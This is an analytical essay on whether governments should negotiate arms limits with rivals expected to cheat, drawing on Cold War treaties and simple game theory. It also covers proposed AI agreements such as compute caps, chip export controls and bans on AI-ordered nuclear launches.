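# Negotiating with rivals that cannot be trusted: arms control and AI governance

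## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. States have mostly practised it with rivals they distrusted. Critics object that a hostile government will sign a limit, break it in secret and benefit from the other side's restraint, so a prudent state should rely on its own strength. Defenders reply that arms control never rested on trust, and that inspections and penalties matter most where trust is missing. Others take a middle view and would negotiate only on narrow points, from a strong position. The same dispute now extends to proposals that competing states limit the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they build or how they use them.

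A rival might propose that neither side deploy missiles of a certain range, or that neither train an AI system with more than a certain amount of compute (processing capacity, mostly in the form of specialised chips). The government that receives the proposal expects the rival to cheat if it can, and has to decide whether to negotiate. The expectation of cheating does not settle that decision, because a government can hold it for quite different reasons, and because "not negotiating" can mean several different policies.

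### What arms control is and what it limits

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, gives the usual definition of arms control. It covers "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that are meant to make war less likely, to limit its extent and destructiveness if it happens, and to reduce the economic and political burden of being prepared for it (quoted in Egel and Vaynman 2021, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*). Enmity is part of the definition, so a rival's hostility cannot by itself be an objection to arms control. The definition does not include trust, treaties or smaller arsenals. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), Schelling argued that a useful measure might require more weapons, or different ones, and might cost more money. One of his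 examples was missile submarines, which are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so their owner has less need to fire quickly on an ambiguous warning.

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, collected some forgotten alternative definitions of arms control in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Robert Bowie defined it as any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability, which leaves out restraint without an agreement. Donald Brennan's test of success was that arms control should reduce the hazards of present armament policies by more than the risk that the control measures introduce. Much of the dispute is about whether arms control can pass Brennan's test, since critics of negotiation think that the added risk, a violation that nobody notices in time, is larger than the hazard removed.

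Arms control agreements have limited many different things. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against missiles. India and Pakistan negotiated an accord in 1988 that restricts attacks rather than weapons. Each country promises not to attack the other's declared civilian nuclear facilities, and the two exchange lists of these facilities.

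An AI agreement might cap the compute used in training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, or restrict the number, sale or location of advanced chips. It might forbid some military uses, such as letting an AI system order the launch of nuclear weapons, or only oblige each state to report serious incidents to the other. Caps on training and chips resemble limits on weapons production, while a ban on a military use is closer to the pledge between India and Pakistan. The difference matters because software is hard to count. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, notes that the same code can be used for espionage, political influence or an attack on nuclear forces. He concludes that states cannot verifiably limit cyber capabilities for attacking command systems, and can at most agree to use them with some care or not to aim them at certain targets. AI models are also software, so negotiators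 have reason to consider limits on chips, which are physical objects, or rules on use.

### Three faults of a counterparty

Governments call a rival untrustworthy when its interests oppose theirs, when it breaks promises that have become inconvenient, or when they cannot see what it is doing. Each of these problems can occur without the others and needs a different remedy, but people often treat them as one.

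A rival with opposed interests may still be honest about them. If every gain for one side were an equal loss for the other, the two would have nothing to negotiate. Schelling argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate because both could lose. Both wanted to avoid a war that a false alarm or a third country might start, and both might save money on weapons programmes that cancel each other out. This common interest, he wrote, "does not depend on trust and good faith". The remedy for opposed interests is to find such an overlap and adjust the terms until both sides gain. Schelling thought that large packages probably help, since any single measure tends to favour one side and combining several partly cancels the biases. Terms can also stop suiting one side as circumstances change. Russia deployed a missile that the INF Treaty forbade, and Perkovich suggests that it may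 have seen the military balance as having shifted against it since 1987. If so, part of the solution was to revise the terms as well as enforce them.

Better terms do not stop a rival that likes the bargain when it signs but breaks it as soon as it would gain by doing so. The remedy is to make violations less advantageous. Egel and Vaynman point out that the usual penalty is for the other side to stop complying too, normally by leaving the treaty, which wrecks the whole agreement. The nuclear deal between Iran and the major powers allowed a more limited penalty. If Iran failed to satisfy the other parties over an accusation of noncompliance, they could restore sanctions without anyone having to leave the deal, and they could lift the sanctions again if Iran reversed the violation.

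Opacity is a problem even with a rival that keeps its word, because outsiders cannot tell that it does. Soviet leaders kept their military sites secret partly out of fear of the United States and partly, according to Egel and Vaynman, because they believed openness would create doubt at home about the authority of the Soviet system. The remedy is monitoring, which does not always require inspectors. From the 1970s the superpowers policed some agreements by "national technical means", the diplomats' term for satellites and other ways of watching a country from outside without its cooperation. Penalties also depend on monitoring, because a state can only punish violations it has noticed. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the factors that affect whether states cooperate. A rival that is both opaque and ready to break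 its word is much harder to deal with than one with only one of these faults.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, distinguish three problems between adversaries. "Mistrust" is doubt about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, "misperception" is a faulty view of its actions, and "misunderstanding" occurs when one side does not know what the other has perceived. A satellite that counts missile silos can reduce misperception, but it reveals little about why a government dug them. Misunderstanding can arise even when the action is public. For example, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, most Americans thought the trip was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. Inspections and penalties would have been useless because nobody had hidden anything or broken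 a promise, but conversation might have helped.

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon traced war between rational states to a similar pair of obstacles: private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and the inability to commit credibly to a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both to a race for superintelligent AI and concludes that the commitment problem is more dangerous. On that view, most of the danger would remain even with better intelligence about a rival's laboratories.

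### What abandoning negotiation can mean

A government that gives up on negotiating with a rival may refuse to talk, talk but refuse to sign an agreement, leave a treaty already in force, or race, which means building beyond the proposed limit in the hope of getting ahead. These policies often appear together in speeches, but governments have historically adopted some without the others.

When Schelling wrote in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had for some time refrained from testing nuclear weapons, with no signed agreement and no right of inspection. He thought the moratorium had probably held, except possibly for the tests that were easiest to disguise, and that each side would probably resume testing if the other did. He considered this real arms control. Patrolling bombers also appeared to stay behind certain lines, which each side communicated simply by not crossing them.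 *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia entry, uses the term more narrowly. It calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron, though it allows for unilateral steps that invite the other side to follow. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article of 1985, treats unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as separate strategies for slowing an arms race, so a state that has ruled out negotiation can still use the other two.

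States can also race and negotiate at the same time. Perkovich describes the common tactic of threatening to build new weapons so that an adversary will stop stalling and negotiate. But if no deal follows, the state may end up with a larger arsenal than it needed, and if a deal does follow, officials and legislators with a stake in the new weapons may keep some of them from being traded away.

Leaving a treaty is different from violating it, and a country may leave even if its rival has complied. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. By his account, Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when the United States left it in 2002. The United States wanted to be free to build defences against states such as Iran and North Korea. In 2023 Russia suspended the transparency process of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear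 weapons, but did not leave the treaty. Proof that a rival cheats therefore matters more for some of these policies than for others. It is a strong argument against signing a limit that nobody can monitor, but hardly an argument against talking. Whether it favours a race depends on what the race would cost and who would win it.

### Agreements without an enforcer

No court or police force can compel a great power to keep a treaty, so game theory would place rival powers in a "non-cooperative game". They can still cooperate in such a game, despite its name. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, van Damme (2014) calls the terminology misleading, because players in both branches of the theory want the best result for themselves. The branches differ in what the rules allow. Cooperative game theory lets players negotiate and form coalitions, and it assumes that an outside mechanism makes their agreements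 binding by enforcing them at no cost. Non-cooperative theory assumes no such mechanism and studies self-enforcing agreements, which each side keeps because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking them.

The central concept of non-cooperative theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Cooperation can be an equilibrium. Two states that both show restraint are in equilibrium if neither would do better by arming while the other holds back. Without an enforcer, however, fewer agreements are possible. The entry *Non-cooperative Games* in the New Palgrave dictionary of economics gives a small example. Two players can reach either of two self-enforcing agreements, one worth 4 to each of them and the other worth 2. A third arrangement would give them 5 each, but a player who broke it would get 6, so without an enforcer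 neither can rely on the other to keep it, and they have to settle for 4. They can do better if they play repeatedly, because a player who cheats then has future gains to lose. The lack of a world government therefore does not settle the dispute, because whether a given limit can enforce itself depends on the payoffs.

### Two games

Two sets of payoffs serve as examples throughout. In both, two states each choose either to restrain (keep to a limit) or to arm (build beyond it). Higher numbers are better for the state that receives them.

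| | Both restrain | Both arm | Arming alone | Restraining alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 1 each | 5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 each | 2 each | 3 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. If the rival doesn't arm, the state gets 5 by arming instead of 3. If the rival does arm, the state gets 1 by arming instead of 0. Both states therefore arm and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if neither armed.

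The stag hunt takes its name from a problem in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. In this game, a state does best by matching its rival's choice. It gets 4 rather than 3 if it matches restraint, and 2 rather than 0 if it matches arming. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are therefore both equilibria, and a state arms only because it fears the other will.

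Mistrust works differently in the two games. Let *p* be the probability that one state assigns to its rival showing restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and arming is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Arming is better by 1 + *p*, which is positive for every value of *p* and largest when the state is certain that its rival will show restraint. Greater trust therefore makes cheating more tempting. Sanctions or a quick military response might take more than 2 points off the payoff from arming alone, which would make restraint the best reply to restraint.

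In the stag hunt, if *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraining is worth 4*p* and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above two thirds. A state that thinks its rival 80 per cent likely to restrain expects 3.2 from restraining and 2.8 from arming, so it restrains. At 60 per cent the figures are 2.4 and 2.6, so the same peaceable state arms. An inspection that raised its estimate from 60 to 80 per cent would lead it to restrain, even with no penalty for violations. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspection achieves nothing unless what the inspectors find can lead to punishment.

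The political scientist Andrew Kydd, whom Wheeler (2008) quotes, defined trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own side. By that definition, a rival with stag-hunt payoffs deserves trust because it gets 4 from mutual cooperation and 3 from exploitation. A rival with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs does not, because it gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 5 from exploitation. Governments cannot observe each other's payoffs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this uncertainty by letting each state be either "normal", with stag-hunt preferences, or "bad", in which case it always arms, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would.

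With the numbers used here, a normal state arms whenever it puts the chance of facing a bad rival above one third. One state's doubt can also lead both to arm. Suppose A thinks B is only 10 per cent likely to be bad, B thinks A is 40 per cent likely to be bad, and each knows the other's estimate. B arms because its estimate is above one third. A expects this and arms too, even though it has little doubt about B's aims. If both estimates are below one third, both states may show restraint, but each may still arm because it expects the other to. Arming is also safer, because it guarantees a payoff of at least 2, while restraint can bring 0.

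Reassurances would do little to lower these estimates. In either game, a state that plans to arm does better if its rival restrains itself, getting 5 instead of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 instead of 2 in the stag hunt. A state therefore has reason to promise restraint whatever it intends. Its offer of a limit is weak evidence of good faith unless making the offer, or living under the limit, requires a sacrifice that a state planning to cheat would refuse to make.

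## The case for giving up negotiation with a rival that cheats

A government can learn little about a rival's intentions from its offer to accept a limit, so it might reasonably decline the offer and rely on its own strength. Much of the recent writing for this position comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. Its co-founder, the British strategist Colin Gray, made the best-known version of the argument, and colleagues there have since applied it to Russia, China and AI.

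### Gray's arms control paradox

Gray (1992), in *House of Cards*, examined the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear negotiations that began in 1969. He concluded that arms control has never worked because it cannot work. He argued that the more motivated states are to fight one another, the less interest they will have in significant limits on their weapons, which he called the arms control paradox. Agreements are therefore either impossible or unimportant, a phrase that echoes the columnist George Will. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, similarly argues that the United States neither wants nor needs an arms control agreement with allies such as Britain or France. He says it might need one with Russia or China, but their aims make a useful agreement unobtainable.

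The paradox rests on Gray's view that political hostility produces armaments, so limiting weapons cannot settle a quarrel, though settling the quarrel can lead to fewer weapons. Treaties would then reflect the state of a relationship without changing it. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*, a tribute to Gray, notes that Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, similarly thought the political relationship had affected the success or failure of arms control much more than arms control had affected the relationship. By Payne's account, American efforts to move Moscow's nuclear forces towards "stability" mostly failed until the Soviet Union collapsed, and arms control had little or nothing to do with the collapse.

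Gray had explained ten years earlier why American negotiators overlooked this, in a 1982 essay that the institute reprinted in Gray (2026), *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*. They entered the talks of the 1970s assuming that each side's programmes respond to the other's, that both sides want to spend less on defence, that large programmes strengthen hardliners, and that both would welcome a ceiling because it would let them turn down excessive requests for weapons. Gray thought all four assumptions were true of the United States, but none was true enough of the Soviet Union to guide policy. Soviet military planning followed the five-year cycle of the whole economy and responded much more to the overall level of American defence spending than to any particular American weapon. If he was right, cancelling a weapon to encourage Soviet restraint would have achieved very little.

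The paradox is weaker than it looks because it assumes that hostility alone determines both how much two states need a limit and how willing they are to accept it. Bitter enemies can still share a fear of a war that neither chose, and Schelling relied on that shared fear. The paradox is also most convincing for close allies and for states bent on war. Many rivals fall between those extremes, and for them a limit might be both possible and useful. Gray's 1982 essay allowed for this by leaving open whether the superpowers shared enough interests for arms control to produce results minimally useful to both.

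Others argue that cause and effect run both ways. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* argues that pursuing restraint can create or reinforce better relations. A roundtable published by ISSF, a forum on international security, adds that even critics had to admit that Cold War negotiations helped to reduce suspicion. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, accepts that the record is mixed but considers arms control still useful, perhaps because it now also includes exchanges of information and other confidence-building measures, which a hostile state might accept while refusing to give up any weapons.

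### Dodge's five fallacies

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues that the United States keeps seeking agreements with hostile states, even though they regularly fail, because of five false expectations. She traces these expectations through a century of American policy.

One belief she rejects is that trade and economic reform will make rivals peaceful. Her main counterexample is China, which grew rich and used part of its wealth to arm. Another is that negotiating improves relations by itself. Officials who believe this come to value the process over the contents of the agreement, and they keep quiet about violations to protect the process.

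Dodge writes that American officials have also believed that rivals build weapons because the United States does, and will stop if it stops. The United States ended nuclear test explosions in the 1990s, cut its tactical nuclear weapons by more than 90 per cent from their Cold War peak and almost stopped modernising its nuclear forces. She says that no adversary reciprocated. Harold Brown made the same complaint about the Soviet Union in 1979: "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build."

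A further error is "mirror imaging", the assumption that a rival reasons as Washington does. Many American officials believed that Moscow would need fewer missiles if it had no American missile defences to overcome. But the Soviet Union expanded its offensive forces after the ABM Treaty of 1972 limited those defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and no Russian build-up followed at first. The same year, the two countries signed the Moscow Treaty, which reduced their long-range nuclear forces. Both episodes count against the theory that defences drive offensive build-ups. But the Moscow Treaty is awkward evidence for giving up negotiation, because it was itself negotiated with Russia.

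The fifth expectation is that other states will keep their agreements, or that consultations and pressure will bring violators back into compliance. Dodge considers the American record on this "abysmal". Schelling's case for arms control did not depend on trade pacifying a rival or talks making it friendly, so Dodge could be right about both without weakening that case. Her evidence on compliance is more damaging, because a limit that only one side observes gives the other a military advantage.

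### The argument, premise by premise

None of these authors makes the case as a single argument, but their writings contain the premises for one. Some premises are structural, meaning that they follow from what states want or how their governments work, and others are empirical, meaning that they depend on how governments have behaved.

1. States acquire arms to serve political aims. (Structural)
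2. A revisionist state, meaning one that wants to change the existing order in its favour, signs a limit only to gain an advantage. (Structural, though deciding which states are revisionist is an empirical matter)
3. Governments under the rule of law keep the limits they sign, while autocracies need not. (Structural as a claim about institutions, empirical as a claim about conduct)
4. Agreements lull the honest side and slow its weapons programmes. (Empirical)
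5. Violations go largely unpunished. (Empirical)
6. The honest side therefore does better by building up its own strength and denying its rival important technology. (The conclusion, which also needs an empirical comparison of the costs)

Almost everyone accepts that arms serve political aims, but some weapons matter more to those aims than others. If a government wants missiles in order to take territory, it can't accept a treaty that removes them without giving up the territory too. But Gray's 1982 essay attributed much of the detail of Soviet programmes to their own inertia and to bureaucratic politics. A government could trade away weapons that exist for such reasons without giving up much politically. Dodge herself advises negotiators to study how the particular weapons under discussion serve the other side's goals, which would be pointless if the answer were always the same.

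The case for giving up depends on the claim that a revisionist state signs only for advantage, in the sense that it signs only when it expects to gain on its rival. If both governments judged every term that way, no limit could satisfy both, since one side's relative gain is the other's relative loss. The claim could also mean that a state signs only when it expects to be better off than without the agreement, but that is true of nearly every government and does not prevent a bargain, because both sides can be better off. Trachtenberg argues directly for the first meaning. He thinks the military build-ups of Russia and China underpin a drive for global dominance, so the two countries will not agree to any meaningful limit on those build-ups.

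However, states that are not revisionist also seek relative gains. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty's creators and supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage. If the American side could seek an advantage in a treaty and still accept real limits, the same motive in Moscow does not prove that Soviet commitments were worthless.

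The argument about the rule of law, often called asymmetric compliance, is the most distinctive part of the case. Dodge argues that divided powers and relative openness make it nearly impossible for the United States to subvert an agreement deliberately. Authoritarian governments face no comparable restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, if only the law-abiding state obeys a limit, it scores one point less than it would with no agreement, and its rival scores four points more.

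In a stag hunt, by contrast, the rule of law helps the democracy get an agreement. A rival with stag-hunt preferences arms only because it fears the other side will, and it has less to fear from a government whose own laws require it to keep its promises. Asymmetric compliance is therefore a reason to avoid unprotected limits with a rival that wants to exploit them, but it is not enough to establish that a particular rival does.

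The constraint on democracies is also looser than the argument suggests, since a government that will not cheat can still withdraw from an agreement. In 1986, as Dodge recounts, President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe SALT II, an agreement on long-range nuclear forces that the Soviet Union had violated and the Senate had never ratified. In her example of nuclear testing, a ratified treaty cannot explain American restraint, because the United States has gone on observing the terms of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty even though the Senate rejected it. She also quotes William Van Cleave, who took part in the SALT negotiations of the 1970s and held that Western democracies always have arms control, even without agreements, because budgets, the media and public opinion limit what they build. If he is right, a democracy that gave up negotiation would still be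 restrained, and would lose the chance to get something in return.

Negotiations can lull a country even before a treaty is signed. Trachtenberg writes that the United States typically delays or cancels the programmes under negotiation while the talks go on. Dodge argues that once there is a treaty, the leaders who presented it as a success do not want to tell voters that the danger has grown, and new weapons become harder to fund. Her main example is the ABM Treaty, after which the United States greatly reduced its work on missile defence while the Soviet Union continued to modernise its own. She also cites Henry Kissinger, who negotiated with Moscow for President Nixon and later said that the SALT talks "may have had a perverse effect" on the willingness of some Americans to face the Soviet build-up.

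Kissinger is right to say "may". A programme that shrinks after a treaty might have shrunk anyway, and Dodge attributes the large Western cuts of the 1990s mostly to optimism about the new world order and a wish to spend the money elsewhere. Negotiation can also have the opposite effect. Perkovich describes weapons that governments begin as bargaining chips and then keep. The evidence for lulling is good enough to justify protecting research and production while talks continue, but it does not show how large the effect usually is.

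Dodge begins her discussion of punishment with an argument by Fred Iklé, later a senior defence official under Reagan. Iklé wrote that detecting a violation is not enough, because whether the violator gains depends on the political and military consequences. Dodge finds that violators have usually faced slight consequences, from Germany after it breached the Versailles Treaty to the Soviet Union and Russia. She argues that this is because one American administration cannot commit the next to a particular response, and because governments dislike admitting that an agreement they promoted has failed.

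This is a strong objection to any treaty whose supporters assume that somebody will respond to cheating. But if cheating goes unanswered because democratic governments are reluctant to act, that reluctance will affect the alternative too. A government that will not spend money or political capital to answer a proven violation may be just as slow to pay for a long build-up without a treaty. Dodge notes that Britain and France put off rearming for as long as they could while Germany broke its obligations. They failed at rearmament as much as at enforcement, and abandoning the treaty would not have corrected this. The conclusion that unilateral strength does better needs evidence about what democracies would actually do without agreements and how a rival would respond, which a list of broken treaties cannot provide.

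### What is added for AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply this case to AI. Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They believe that China favours international limits on AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies will enforce the rules in the United States while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure that nobody in China has to follow them. They also think that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them.

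Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI is unsuited to arms control. Classic agreements count weapons and cap their number, but AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model could draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help to design proteins, with no change that an inspector could see. In their view, states are really competing over the inputs to AI: chips and the factories that make them, skilled people and electricity. They therefore call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons to be counted, and they say the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025 both make it. A note at the end of their paper discloses that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that the section's ideas came out of a conversation between Claude and one of the authors.

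The category error is a problem for caps on what AI systems can do, but it matters less for other agreements. Countries don't need to count models to promise never to let an AI system order a nuclear launch, or to accept a duty to report serious accidents. Both commitments might be hard to verify, but they would not obviously slow the leading country's research.

Some invented numbers can make their point about the follower more exact. Suppose the leading country is twelve months ahead, both countries advance at the same speed, and they agree to halve that speed. If the leader complies and the follower secretly does not, the follower gains half a month every month and draws level after two years. If both comply, the same amount of work still separates them, but it takes the follower two years instead of one. So a limit on speed favours the follower only if it cheats. But if the two agree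 instead to a fixed ceiling, building nothing above a level the leader has already reached, the follower can catch up completely without breaking a rule. The leader's objection to a ceiling would then be justified even against an honest rival, and better verification would not remove it, though different terms might.

Dodge and Hochberg also warn that agreements on technology with both civilian and military uses tend to spread it. Their example is "Atoms for Peace", which President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to offer other countries nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of what those countries received ended up in weapons programmes. The worry is reasonable for China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which includes technology sharing. It has little bearing on a cap on training runs, which would not require anyone to share technology.

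They propose instead to deny rivals the inputs needed for AI and to develop it faster than they can. The United States and its allies hold most of the important inputs, including advanced chips and the machines that make them. They want strict controls on exports of all these inputs to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would extend the controls to software, skilled workers and the use of chips through cloud services. They cite estimates that the advantage will have a half-life of five to ten years, and believe that good policy could make it ten. They also want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible, which they call the only plausible way to keep its lead.

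Denying chips to a rival relies on some of the same measurements that Dodge and Hochberg consider impossible. They write that computing time, models, engineering talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". But an official who enforces an export control also has to find out who has the chips and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg concede that today's controls leak and take this as further proof that an AI treaty would be unenforceable, but the leaks are equally a problem for the controls. Denial does have one real advantage, since it needs neither China's consent nor inspectors inside China. Still, if governments learned to track chips well enough to deny them to a rival, they could use much of the same knowledge to police an agreement.

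Speed has a similar weakness. According to the paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on the outputs of Western models. If followers can learn from the leader's products this way, a faster leader also speeds up its followers, and it keeps its lead only if it can prevent the copying.

### How far each author would go

These writers differ on policy. Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, would stop negotiating but keep talking, which he sums up as "Discussions, Da; Negotiations, Nyet". He suggests reviving contacts between the American and Russian armed forces to learn more about Russian programmes, though he expects little from these contacts. He thinks arms control will fail as long as Russia and China see the United States as the main obstacle to their ambitions. Dodge and Hochberg go further and reject any framework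 for AI, because they consider multilateral governance a diversion at best and a means of attack at worst.

Dodge is more moderate in her longer study. She writes that the United States is probably safer without treaties "as typically practiced to date", and that it should not rush into another. But she also advises giving every American negotiating team a "red team" to challenge its assumptions and watch for the five fallacies. Negotiators should begin with the other state's political goals, adapt their approach to that state, and stop treating a signature as success. Before Congress approves a treaty, it should demand an analysis of the most likely violations, along with concrete consequences for each. The nuclear weapons complex should be able to respond, which for her includes being ready to conduct a fully instrumented nuclear test within two years.

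She says it is safe to assume that hostile authoritarian states will violate their agreements and that nobody will be able to bring them back into compliance. This claim fits poorly with her recommendations. If it were always true, a red team could improve only the American response to violations, and the United States would do better not to sign. Her advice makes more sense if some agreements are worth having even with a rival that may break them, provided the United States prepares for violations.

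Most of the premises support a more limited conclusion than giving up negotiation. If autocracies can cheat more easily than democracies, if treaties lull the honest side and if violations go unpunished, a government should not rely on a hostile state's promise. It should keep its own programmes alive, watch the other side and decide in advance how it will respond to violations. It can do all of this inside an agreement. To justify giving up agreements altogether, a critic has to show that the rival will accept no limit that leaves both sides better off. Whether the rival would accept one depends on what it wants. Gray believed that Americans were prone to misjudge what Moscow wanted, in both directions. In 1982 he warned them not to swing from believing that Moscow was coming to share their idea of stability to being convinced that it was deliberately pursuing clear superiority.

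## The case for negotiating without trust

People who favour negotiating with a hostile rival hold that an agreement needs an outcome both sides want to avoid and a way for each side to notice if the other cheats. A government can look for both even if it thinks the worst of its rival.

### A shared interest in place of good faith

Enemies can bargain, as Schelling argued, because both can lose from their rivalry. President Lyndon Johnson made much the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in a secret letter of January 1967, which Perkovich quotes. Johnson wrote that Congress and the public were pressing him to build missile defences and more offensive weapons. He expected that if he gave in, Kosygin would feel compelled to do the same, and both countries would bear "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. This argument did not require either man to trust the other. By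 Perkovich's account, the letter began the process that led to the SALT talks and the ABM Treaty.

Egel and Vaynman think people often misuse the word "trust" in this debate. It helps if a negotiator believes the other side is serious about the talks, but this is different from believing that it will comply with whatever it signs. States often negotiate without believing that. They do need to judge that the rival sees some benefit in cooperating. This is still a judgement about the rival's thinking, but a much narrower one than whether the rival is honest or peaceful.

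### Hostile relations and past cheating

If Gray's paradox were right, states could never reach useful agreements when relations were bad. Egel and Vaynman reply that states have signed agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. SALT I in 1972 and the Moscow Treaty in 2002 came during relatively calm periods. Egel and Vaynman's main example from a tense period is the INF Treaty of 1987. Talks also tend to last for years, so they may begin under one set of leaders and end under another. A government that waits for relations to improve may miss its chance to reach an agreement.

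The INF Treaty is a less clear example than they suggest. Perkovich counts it among the treaties that both encouraged and reflected better relations. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, notes that nuclear talks had deadlocked by 1983 and that Reagan began more serious negotiations around the time he toned down his rhetoric. But the treaty's origins show that a negotiation may need little good faith at the start. In November 1981, Reagan proposed eliminating the missiles in question. Richard Perle, the defence official who persuaded him, partly wanted to win support in Congress for new weapons, according to Perkovich. Gallagher places Perle among the officials who wanted talks only for public relations and insisted on terms that Moscow would hate. Moscow surprised them by accepting six years later, but only after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power.

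Perle also put forward a version of the paradox, and Perkovich directs his reply at Perle. Perkovich grants that restraints are easier to negotiate when relations are settled, but he thinks that designing and negotiating a limit can itself improve relations, as he believes it did at times during the Cold War. He cites Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, who said that for Gorbachev scaling down the Cold War basically meant scaling down the arms race. If so, Gray was wrong to treat weapons as only a symptom of the quarrel. However, Gorbachev already wanted a better relationship, and the same talks might not have changed the mind of a leader who did not.

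Perkovich adds that trying to negotiate carries "little material danger". He sees no evidence that any arms limit accepted by the United States or Russia contributed significantly to an attack on that country. This standard leaves out the harms that Dodge and Trachtenberg mostly complain of, which are delayed programmes and lost advantages. But those harms come from slowing work during the talks or accepting bad terms, and a government can negotiate without doing either.

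Egel and Vaynman also argue that past cheating should not rule out a new agreement. The Soviet Union broke SALT II by developing the SS-25 missile and by encrypting test data that it was supposed to share. It broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk. Many Americans wanted to leave both agreements before making any further deal. The superpowers still went ahead with the talks that produced the INF Treaty and START I, which reduced long-range nuclear weapons. They did not resolve the earlier violations until 1989. Egel and Vaynman write that neither SALT II nor the ABM Treaty collapsed because of the cheating. This is true of the ABM Treaty, but it is hard to reconcile with Reagan's announcement in 1986 that the United States would no longer observe SALT II. Even so, the two countries signed the INF Treaty the following year.

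One state's cheating also does not always encourage others to cheat. Egel and Vaynman point out that no flood of chemical attacks followed the Syrian government's violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no rush for nuclear weapons followed North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These examples are only weak evidence that the treaties held other states back, because most of those states may not have wanted the weapons anyway.

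A treaty that one side is breaking may still be worth keeping for the information it provides. The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Concerns about Russia's compliance went back to at least 2010, and the Trump administration cited Russian violations as its reason for leaving. Egel and Vaynman wrote in 2021 that they thought leaving had hurt the United States. They say that information from the flights had been critical in addressing Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. American officials could also show it to allies, or to Russia, without revealing secret sources.

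This argument works best for treaties whose main benefit is information. A state that obstructs observation flights mostly gains secrecy, and the other side still learns something from the flights that go ahead. The argument is weaker for caps on weapons, because a state that breaks the cap gains weapons and the other side has to weigh what it learns against the weapons it has given up.

### Substitutes for goodwill, belief and promises

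Rivals that don't trust each other can rely on reciprocity, verification and commitment devices instead. Under reciprocity, each side holds back only as long as the other does, so neither depends on the other's goodwill. Verification lets each side check what the other is doing without having to believe its account. Commitment devices take the place of promises by penalizing a side that backs out or making it difficult to do so.

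Reciprocity can work even between enemy soldiers during a war. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes how troops on the western front in the First World War often refrained from shooting to kill, provided that the enemy did the same. In the summer of 1915, soldiers could easily have shelled the ration wagons crowding the road behind the enemy's trenches, but they mostly held back because the enemy would have stopped their own rations in return. These truces violated the orders of the high commands. They were possible because the same small units faced each other for long periods, so a unit that broke the truce could expect retaliation. Axelrod concludes that the foundation of cooperation "is not really trust, but the durability of the relationship".

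States can make their restraint conditional in the same way. Perkovich lists a proposal for the United States and Russia each to pledge to stay within New START's limits if the other did. Egel and Vaynman note that such direct exchanges suit a small number of parties. In a treaty with many members, states commit to general standards of behaviour instead of bargaining one to one. If a member responded to a violation by dropping its own restraint, it would also drop it towards the members that had complied.

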